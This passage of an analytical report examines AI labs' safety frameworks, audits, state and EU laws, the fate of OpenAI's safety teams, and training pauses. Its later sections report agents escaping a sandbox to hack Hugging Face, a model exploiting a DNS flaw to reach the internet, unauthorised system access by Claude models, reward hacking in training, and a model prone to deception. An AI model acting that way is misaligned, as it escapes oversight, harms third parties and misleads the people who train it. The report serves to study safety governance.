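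A conditional promise can work better. Suppose both labs promise to delay unless the other launches, and each can see the other's launch and respond within days. If Lab A launches, Lab B will follow and both will end up near 2, whereas waiting would give Lab A 3. OpenAI's adjustment clause could discourage a competitor in this way, though the company did not present it as a threat. The checks that OpenAI promises to make first would weaken this effect by slowing its response. They would also stop it from reacting to a false rumour about a competitor's safeguards, and that might matter more.

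### What the game leaves out

The labs in the game choose once, but real labs release models every few months. If they play many rounds, and each delays as long as the other always has, a lab that launches gains one point now (4 instead of 3) but loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). The lab does at least as well by continuing to delay if it values each round at least half as much as the one before it.

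That condition seems easy for an ordinary business to meet, but it is harder if executives believe that the winner of the next round will take the whole market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes competition between AI labs as an existential race for market share. A company that expects to disappear if it loses won't give much weight to its reputation five years from now.

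Customers may punish an unsafe launch without a regulator's help. A bank that loses data because of a faulty AI agent will look for another supplier, and the lab might lose more than the one point it gained. Trout argues that markets work better for such product accidents than for catastrophes that mostly hurt people who never bought the product. Customers can't compare labs on the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened. A lab also can't pay more than it owns, so it may ignore any losses beyond that amount.

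Reputation can work against safety too, because labs share some of it. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged trust in the whole industry. Suppose each unsafe launch takes 0.8 points from each lab through lost public trust. If Lab B delays, Lab A still gets 3.2 by launching and only 3 by delaying. If Lab B launches, Lab A gets 0.4 by launching and 0.2 by delaying. So both launch and get 0.4 each. The shared harm leaves both labs far worse off but doesn't change either lab's choice, because each bears only half of the harm it causes.

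Another assumption in the game is that the labs know the measure is worth a three-month delay. If it doesn't improve safety, both labs should launch, and a penalty would only delay them for no benefit. The game also leaves out disagreement within a lab. A chief executive may see a launch as worth 4 points while the head of safety foresees a serious accident, and the lab's framework then determines which of them has to persuade the other.

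An agreement between two labs is less useful if a third can launch freely, and the labs do not all operate under the same government. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace. That would amount to an agreement to delay together, but each lab would still want a way to check that the others were complying.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and supported every score with a quotation from the framework and a reason.

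Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new ideas.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
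| Governance, meaning who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies need little new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a role in detail. Analysing risks is harder, and even the combined best practices score only 39% on it.

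All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. This weakens the other parts of a commitment, because if a framework rules out "severe" harm without giving a probability or scale, the executive who approves a release has no definite limit to compare the test results with.

The researchers scored what the documents promise, which may be more or less than the companies do, and they mostly gave credit for including a commitment rather than for its quality. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it handles a third of its risks. Other assessors could choose different weights. The standard is also demanding, since AI labs have had a few years to develop practices that airlines built up over decades, and the researchers say the low scores may be natural. The ratings date from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so its lead may have changed.

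Ratings can still help a safety team. If they show that a competitor has committed to a named risk officer, the team can rebut a manager who says no company could. The researchers cite evidence that AI companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them.

### Audits and laws

An auditor can check whether a company did what its documents say. In the GPT-4 case, someone with access to the safety board's records could have compared the list of approved features with the list of released ones in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more confidential information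 and examine more of the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

The auditors' independence matters as much as their access. Most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. When a lab does give assessors confidential access, it usually negotiates the terms privately and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A company that pays its auditor can also look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms, disclosure of financial ties and another body to check the auditors. They also note that an audit can go out of date within days if the lab changes a model, so it may be of little use by the next launch.

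State laws have begun to add the penalties and outside checks that voluntary commitments lack. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents quickly. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's audit law uses outside auditors, so the state does not have to rely entirely on a developer's own account.

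The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

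These fines have very different effects in the two-lab game. Suppose one point is worth $500 million to a lab with a turnover of $20 billion. An American fine of $1 million is 0.002 points, far too little to change the decision to launch. A European fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 1.2 points, which is enough if the lab expects to pay it. If the lab thinks it has an even chance of escaping the fine, the expected penalty falls to 0.6 points and launching is again the better choice. Because their fines are so small, the American laws will have to work mainly through publicity, court orders and the discomfort of explaining a broken promise to a regulator.

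California took a broader approach on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that puts growth and rapid development first.

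According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to its detailed published reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack.

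The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, but it might count differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The state also wants court orders making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits those practices earned, which are a greater risk to the company.

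Insurers could also penalise careless labs before anything goes wrong. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that they could charge these labs more or refuse to cover a lab that skips certain precautions. But insurance pays for part of the damage, which gives a lab less reason to be careful, so the insurer has to monitor the lab closely. Trout doubts that the right arrangement would arise by itself. He wants governments to require cover for catastrophic risks in a way that encourages a specialised insurer or one that the labs own jointly.

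Any rule that punishes a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. A lawyer at a lab might reasonably advise executives to replace "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing". Legislators can avoid this by specifying the safeguards themselves, but then they need to know which safeguards work, and they will have to revise the law as models change. As a compromise, the EU lets companies show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which sets out what a safety framework must contain but leaves them to write much of the detail.

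## How have safety teams lost leadership support?

Safety frameworks commit labs to act once a model becomes dangerous. They rarely specify how many people or chips the safety team will have before then, so executives decide that in budgets that outsiders don't see. OpenAI made an exception in 2023, when it publicly promised a share of its compute to one research problem, but within a year it had disbanded the main team working on it.

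### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems and warned that they might fail.

The plan needed a lot of compute. The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale to do much of the later work. The team also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would catch them. OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating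 ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The most detailed account of what followed is Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which drew on half a dozen sources who knew the team's work. OpenAI reassessed its compute allocations every quarter, and the sources said the team's share never came close to 20%. A four-year promise would have to get through 16 of these reviews, and in each one somebody could argue that another project was more urgent.

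Between rounds, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Executives routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI replied to Kahn.

The team still did some of its research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

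Any single refusal may have been reasonable. A manager with no spare chips can delay a research project until the next quarter without obvious harm, and a team of about 25 people might have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute well in its first year. But the team was still far below the promised share when it asked for more. Promising a share in advance is meant to prevent quarterly arguments over compute, and the executives seem to have had those arguments despite the promise.

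### The loss of a sponsor

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Sutskever, a director, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. When the staff rebelled, he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it. OpenAI rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board. He never came back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Some reports said he led the team remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work.

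Leike was still there and could explain what the team needed, but according to the sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Without him, Superalignment had little to bargain with, because unlike a product team it had no revenue to point to, and it expected its work to take years.

Five sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the board crisis, but one disagreed, saying the problems had been there from the start. Both accounts could be true if an existing shortage got worse, but they suggest different remedies. If the crisis caused the shortage, the team's mistake was to depend on one sponsor, and a second might have saved it. If the shortage came first, a co-founder on the board could not get the compute that his own company had publicly promised him, and more sponsors might not have helped.

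In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), Leike says that safety culture declined over "the past years", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months as it struggled to get compute.

Leike made these comments on 17 May 2024, after resigning. OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI by late August, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

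Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. This is a respectable view, and it gives a company good reason to shrink a research programme built on the opposite one. OpenAI could have withdrawn its promise of compute and explained why, but their reply, as Kahn reports it, did not do so.

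### Why nobody could check the promise

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team had received only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. This fits the earlier accounts of "far less" than 20%. The age of the hardware also matters, because if the team's chips were half as fast as the average, 2% of the chips would supply only about 1% of the processing.

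Even so, an outsider could not have proved that OpenAI was breaking its promise, because nobody had specified what the 20% meant. One of Kahn's sources said that even the team was never told how to calculate it. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, the team would have been on schedule with 1–2% in its first year, and OpenAI disbanded it long before the large allocation was due.

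The phrase "secured to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and that its compute triples every year. The promise then comes to 20 units, or 5 units a year if spread evenly over four years. The team's allocation stays the same each year, but its share of OpenAI's compute falls from 5% in the first year to 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth.

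| Possible meaning of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 20 |
| 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| A fifth of all OpenAI's compute each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The last version amounts to 40 times as much compute as the first. OpenAI's wording does not support that reading, but a casual reader could easily have understood the promise that way. The South China Morning Post, for example, reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years".

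It was also unclear who should receive the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute. The company could therefore have counted other teams' alignment work towards the 20%, and for some of that work, this might have been fair. Kahn's sources knew what one team had received, which could be less than the total OpenAI gave to alignment.

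OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023, when it would hand over each part, or whose work qualified, so outsiders could not check the promise. In the invented example, a checkable promise might give the head of alignment 1.25 units every quarter until July 2027 and require the finance chief to report to the board how much was delivered. Sutskever, as a director, would then have seen any shortfall within three months.

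### Teams that closed or moved

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team as working on policies to help both the company and society at large. According to Futurism, Brundage's resignation led OpenAI to dissolve the team. His colleague Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards and wrote that some of the changes over the previous year had unsettled her.

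OpenAI later closed its Mission Alignment team too. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), an unsigned commentary, counted two dedicated alignment teams that the company had dissolved by February 2026. It is a weak source for the facts, but it sensibly argues that a company that dissolves a team loses its members' knowledge of why a safeguard was introduced and which near misses came before it. A new manager may then see only an expensive rule that nobody can explain.

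A bigger change came in July 2026, when OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff he was leaving and the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, relaying a report by Wired, adds that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places the change in a long line of safety departures and closed teams. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company with a poor record on earlier mergers can still have a good reason for a new one.

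The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The Next Web first published that article without asking OpenAI for comment and then updated it.

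Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle biological risk, cybersecurity and other subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says these staff all report to Jain, but Constantin is concerned that no single team now sees all the risks together.

Who combines the findings matters more than whether this still counts as a team. If the cyber group finds that a model can break into a server, and the self-improvement group finds that it can retrain a copy of itself, somebody has to see that the same model could improve itself on someone else's computers. Jain could notice this risk if both reports reach her in time and she has staff to compare them. Under the old arrangement, noticing it would have been part of one team's ordinary work.

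### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases.

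OpenAI's dispute with three staffers it fired is about confidential information rather than a refused budget request or a resignation. In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (AFP, in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*).

Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and he points out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that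 he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they followed the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to the news site The Information. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also say they coordinated their outside contacts with directors and top executives, and that Wang told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email.

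OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In the public statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI also said it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

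The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. A lab can't let every employee decide which secrets to give to outsiders, however good the cause. It may also have good reasons to keep an investigation private, but a company with a weak case could give the same explanation. The researchers' earlier public criticism supports either side. In September Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This suggests that the company tolerated criticism, but it also gave OpenAI's leaders a reason to find him inconvenient.

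The effect on colleagues depends less on OpenAI's motive. Researchers who work with outside evaluators now know that Korbak lost his job over something he did with METR, but not what it was, so their safest response is to share less. OpenAI could reduce the damage without discussing the three individuals by publishing a rule on what staff may give evaluators and who must approve it.

OpenAI had not withdrawn from METR by November, although Korbak had feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to do so. That month it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

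Altman had promised in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, but Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of that. The assessments are short, the evaluators can't read the staff's internal messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey, but its first assessment covers one large training run. All three dismissed researchers consider this a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls it a first phase, and longer engagements in 2027 would support that.

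### Robinson's criticism of the culture

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time because he thought the whole company was too careless. Nobody accused him of leaking anything.

Mint quotes him as saying that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes the work needs. He attributed this to the company's leaders, writing that they had succeeded through extreme confidence and so humility did not come naturally to them. Their approach to safety, he wrote, began with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but that the pace inside the company made this next to impossible.

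If Robinson is right, a safety team could get almost nothing approved before an accident and nearly everything it asks for afterwards. OpenAI widened its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, which fits this pattern. Its restrictions on Astra fit less well, because it imposed them before that model had caused an accident, though only weeks after the attack.

Explanations based on culture are hard to test because almost any decision can look like a sign of too much optimism in hindsight. But someone with access to OpenAI's records could test Robinson's explanation by listing the company's main safeguards and counting how many it adopted before it had an incident of the kind each one is meant to prevent. A high number would be evidence against his explanation.

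### Departures from other labs

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left the company in February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Tech Brew (2026) adds that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most".

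Sharma was also the first author of the 2025 paper on constitutional classifiers. Anthropic adopted those classifiers and assigned more staff to make them cheaper, so his team had the kind of support that Superalignment lacked. His letter is evidence of strain inside Anthropic, but it does not show that executives refused his team anything.

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. A bigger budget for his team would not have resolved this complaint. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left in February over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. She worried that this business model would push the company to abandon its promises to users.

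Entrepreneur includes xAI among the companies whose former staff have raised alarms. Much less is public about how xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind divide resources among their teams than about how OpenAI does. OpenAI has had a boardroom crisis, several lawsuits and many former employees willing to talk. Safety teams at the other three labs may have lost similar arguments without anyone telling a reporter, so the lack of public information is not evidence that they are better off.

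### Separate teams or safety within research

When OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, it moved the researchers into its main research organisation. Critics saw this as a sign that the company was not serious about safety. But several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them" attitude.

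Integrating safety work into development teams has practical advantages when a safety measure is ready to adopt. An engineer who works on the training software every day can see in a morning how to add a monitor to it, while a separate safety team might take weeks. The researchers who will have to work with the monitor can also object while it is still easy to change. This is the earlier and more direct role that Chen described. A separate team may hear about a new model only after the launch date is fixed, when almost any request would mean a delay.

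The drawback of merging the safety and research teams is that safety engineers become easier to reassign when research falls behind. Suppose a research director's next model is three weeks late, and she wants to move five engineers who build monitors onto it. She may be right to want them, but if they report to her, she can move them with a short message and nobody else has to hear about it. If they belong to a separate team, she has to ask the head of safety, who can refuse or take the disagreement to an executive.

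A compute shortage is also easier for outsiders to notice when the safety team is separate. Outsiders learned of Superalignment's shortage because it was a separate team that had asked other managers for chips, and several people remembered the refusals. If the researchers had belonged to a larger group, its manager could have given them just as little compute when dividing her own budget, and there would have been no refused request to report.

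Being a separate team did not save Superalignment, however. It had its own name and leaders but no control over its compute, so separation cut it off from the main research group without giving it much independence. An executive can also abolish a separate team in a day, whereas it is much harder to do without safety engineers who maintain software that every training run needs.

Separation makes the most sense for people who judge whether a model is safe enough. They will find it harder to report a bad result if their manager is responsible for the launch, even if the manager never mentions it. A research programme that won't be useful for years also benefits from a protected budget, because it will lose out to work with faster results in most quarterly reviews. Engineers who build and maintain safeguards probably do better within research.

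A lab can keep the builders inside research and have the assessors report to someone who isn't responsible for a launch. OpenAI's arrangement since July 2026 only partly does this. The safety teams report to Glaese, who also oversees research, so she settles ordinary disputes between the two. This may be faster than having two vice presidents work them out. The Safety Advisory Group still reviews major releases, but it doesn't manage anyone's daily work and can't return engineers to a safety project.

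### What the cases share

Several changes to OpenAI's safety teams came as a leader left. Superalignment closed after Sutskever and Leike had gone, AGI Readiness closed after Brundage resigned, and the 2026 merger coincided with Heidecke's departure. Leaders sometimes resign because they see that support has gone, so the departures didn't necessarily cause the changes. Leike's team was short of compute before he resigned. The public accounts of Heidecke's departure don't establish whether the departure or the loss of support came first.

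The work rarely stopped as soon as a team closed. Superalignment's researchers got other jobs in the company, and the Preparedness work went to senior staff elsewhere, so it is hard to tell a reorganisation from a cut. A list of the old team's projects, showing which still had an owner, staff and compute a year later, would help distinguish the two. OpenAI has not published such a list for any of these teams.

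Trust broke down in both directions, and more compute would not have restored it. OpenAI's leaders said they could no longer trust the three researchers they dismissed. Robinson had lost confidence in the leaders, as had Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024 after he "gradually lost trust" in their ability to handle very capable AI responsibly.

### The bias of relying on people who left

Most of this evidence comes from people who left or who spoke anonymously, so it is weak evidence of how common their views are among safety staff. Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff, of whom 20 are deeply unhappy with the leadership. Ten of those 20 resign and talk to reporters. Of the 180 who are reasonably content, only two do. A reporter who interviews all 12 will hear serious complaints from ten of them, or 83%, although only 10% of the staff are deeply unhappy. The ten may still be right, since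 a small group can notice a problem that their colleagues have missed.

Other pressures keep critics quiet. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that allowed the company to take back equity they had already earned if they criticised it publicly. Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never used it, and the company was changing its exit paperwork. Even an unused clause would have made many people careful. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their equity, their jobs or both.

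Current employees also have reason to keep quiet. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that after the dismissals in October 2026, most outside commentators believed the researchers, while OpenAI's staff did not comment. Staff may have stayed silent because they agreed with the company, knew facts they couldn't share, or were afraid.

Concern about safety extends beyond the employees who resigned or lost their jobs. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition that asked the US government to pace AI development. But an employee could sign because of competition between labs and still think that OpenAI treats its own safety teams well.

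## How have safety teams won support for costly changes?

OpenAI's executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests for spare compute. By the summer of 2026, they were stopping entire training runs over safety concerns, and Anthropic had taken about 150 engineers off its products. Accidents explain part of the difference. Rules the companies had written in advance and tests of their own models explain some of the rest.

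### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune, they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had meant them to stay inside the sandbox.

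OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the safeguards on its public products would, in the company's view, have prevented the attack. OpenAI could not have switched them all on for the test, because evaluators can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. But it could have monitored the test more closely. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely monitoring agents' logs was basic practice.

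OpenAI gained a second reason to act on the night of 6 August, when it concluded after a few days of tests that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Because the company's framework already required safeguards during a Critical model's development, the staff who tested Astra only had to show that it might have reached that level.

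OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had also paused some RL training for two weeks. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, when the company restarted it under new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold as of 1 September.

The company gave up training time, engineers' time and an earlier release of Astra, but smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

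OpenAI used the pause partly to widen its monitoring, which uses more compute, and to require staff to clear a serious alarm or pause the activity within 30 minutes of receiving it. The alarm may take up to 30 minutes to reach them, so an agent could carry on for up to an hour.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The details suggest that the attack led to the wider monitoring, and the finding about Astra led to the stricter rule for that model. The wider monitoring covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was only at the High level, so the framework's rule for Critical models doesn't explain its inclusion, but it had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The stricter rule for Astra dates from the finding about that model.

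OpenAI has not said who first proposed the pause, although its leadership makes such decisions. Sam Altman publicly defended the pause. He said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

### A second escape and a shelved model

The August work left gaps. OpenAI had replaced live internet access during training with a stored copy of parts of the web. But on 20 September, a model in training found and used a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days.

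During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. It had kept a few outside connections for tasks such as logging and checking identities, and Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no internet route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

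By then OpenAI had also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch that month. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not decide alone whether to release a potentially dangerous product. His objection would hold even if OpenAI always decided well, because outsiders have no way to overrule a bad decision.

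GPT-6.1 is the clearest case in which a safety team's test results stopped a launch at OpenAI. The model had not caused a public accident. But the decision became public just eight days after the second escape, when an executive would have found it unusually hard to argue for releasing a model that exceeded its instructions.

### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the company's largest shift of staff, a move of 150 product engineers, to early April, before its accidents came to light in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move together with the pauses that followed the accidents, which could wrongly suggest that the accidents led to the move.

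Anthropic says its security team started the effort because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were also using so many autonomous agents that the usual access controls were no longer suitable.

The engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. With exit criteria, product managers know what must be done before their engineers return, and the security team doesn't lose those engineers as soon as a launch falls behind.

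Anthropic had made two smaller sacrifices by then. One came in February, when it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat in RL training, for example by adding notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling on disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. The company threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier version.

For about a month starting in April, the lab stopped all changes to its RL environments, the practice tasks on which models train. It was producing new environments faster than staff could check them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. During the freeze, staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

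The July incidents revealed a problem this work had missed. During evaluations, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. OpenAI's disclosure of an accident prompted Anthropic to search its own records, find the incidents and make changes.

Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

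In mid-August, before it disclosed these pauses, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The statement and the pauses are compatible, because a lab can stop its riskiest training tasks and keep developing the model. But anyone comparing Anthropic with OpenAI that week would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

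### Do only accidents win support?

Some of the decisions to accept a cost came after an accident outside the company's control, and others did not.

| Decision | What came before | What the lab gave up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 testing, 2022–23 | No known accident | Several months before release |
| Mythos Preview rollback, February 2026 | Signs of cheating in training | Three days of training |
| Anthropic's RL freeze, April | Flawed tasks and training errors | About a month of changes |
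| Anthropic's security effort, April | Growing exposure to attack | 150 engineers' usual work and most new features |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, April | The model's hacking ability | Sales to the general public |
| OpenAI's RL pause, August | The Hugging Face attack and the finding about Astra | Two weeks of some training |
| Anthropic's pauses, August | Unauthorised access to real systems | Evaluations and several weeks of higher-risk RL |
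| OpenAI's second pause, September | An escape during training | 11 days of its most advanced training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Poor alignment results | An October launch |

Six of the nine decisions did not directly follow an accident, although the shelving of GPT-6.1 came soon after one. The companies chose what to disclose, so the table can't show how often accidents influence their decisions overall. Four of the five cases before July 2026 are Anthropic's.

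GPT-4 is the weakest counterexample. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and said it had spent more than six months making the model safer and better aligned. That was a long wait for a company with a strong new product, but the same work also made GPT-4 more useful, and rivals had nothing comparable on sale. OpenAI did not say how much sooner it would have released the model without the safety work.

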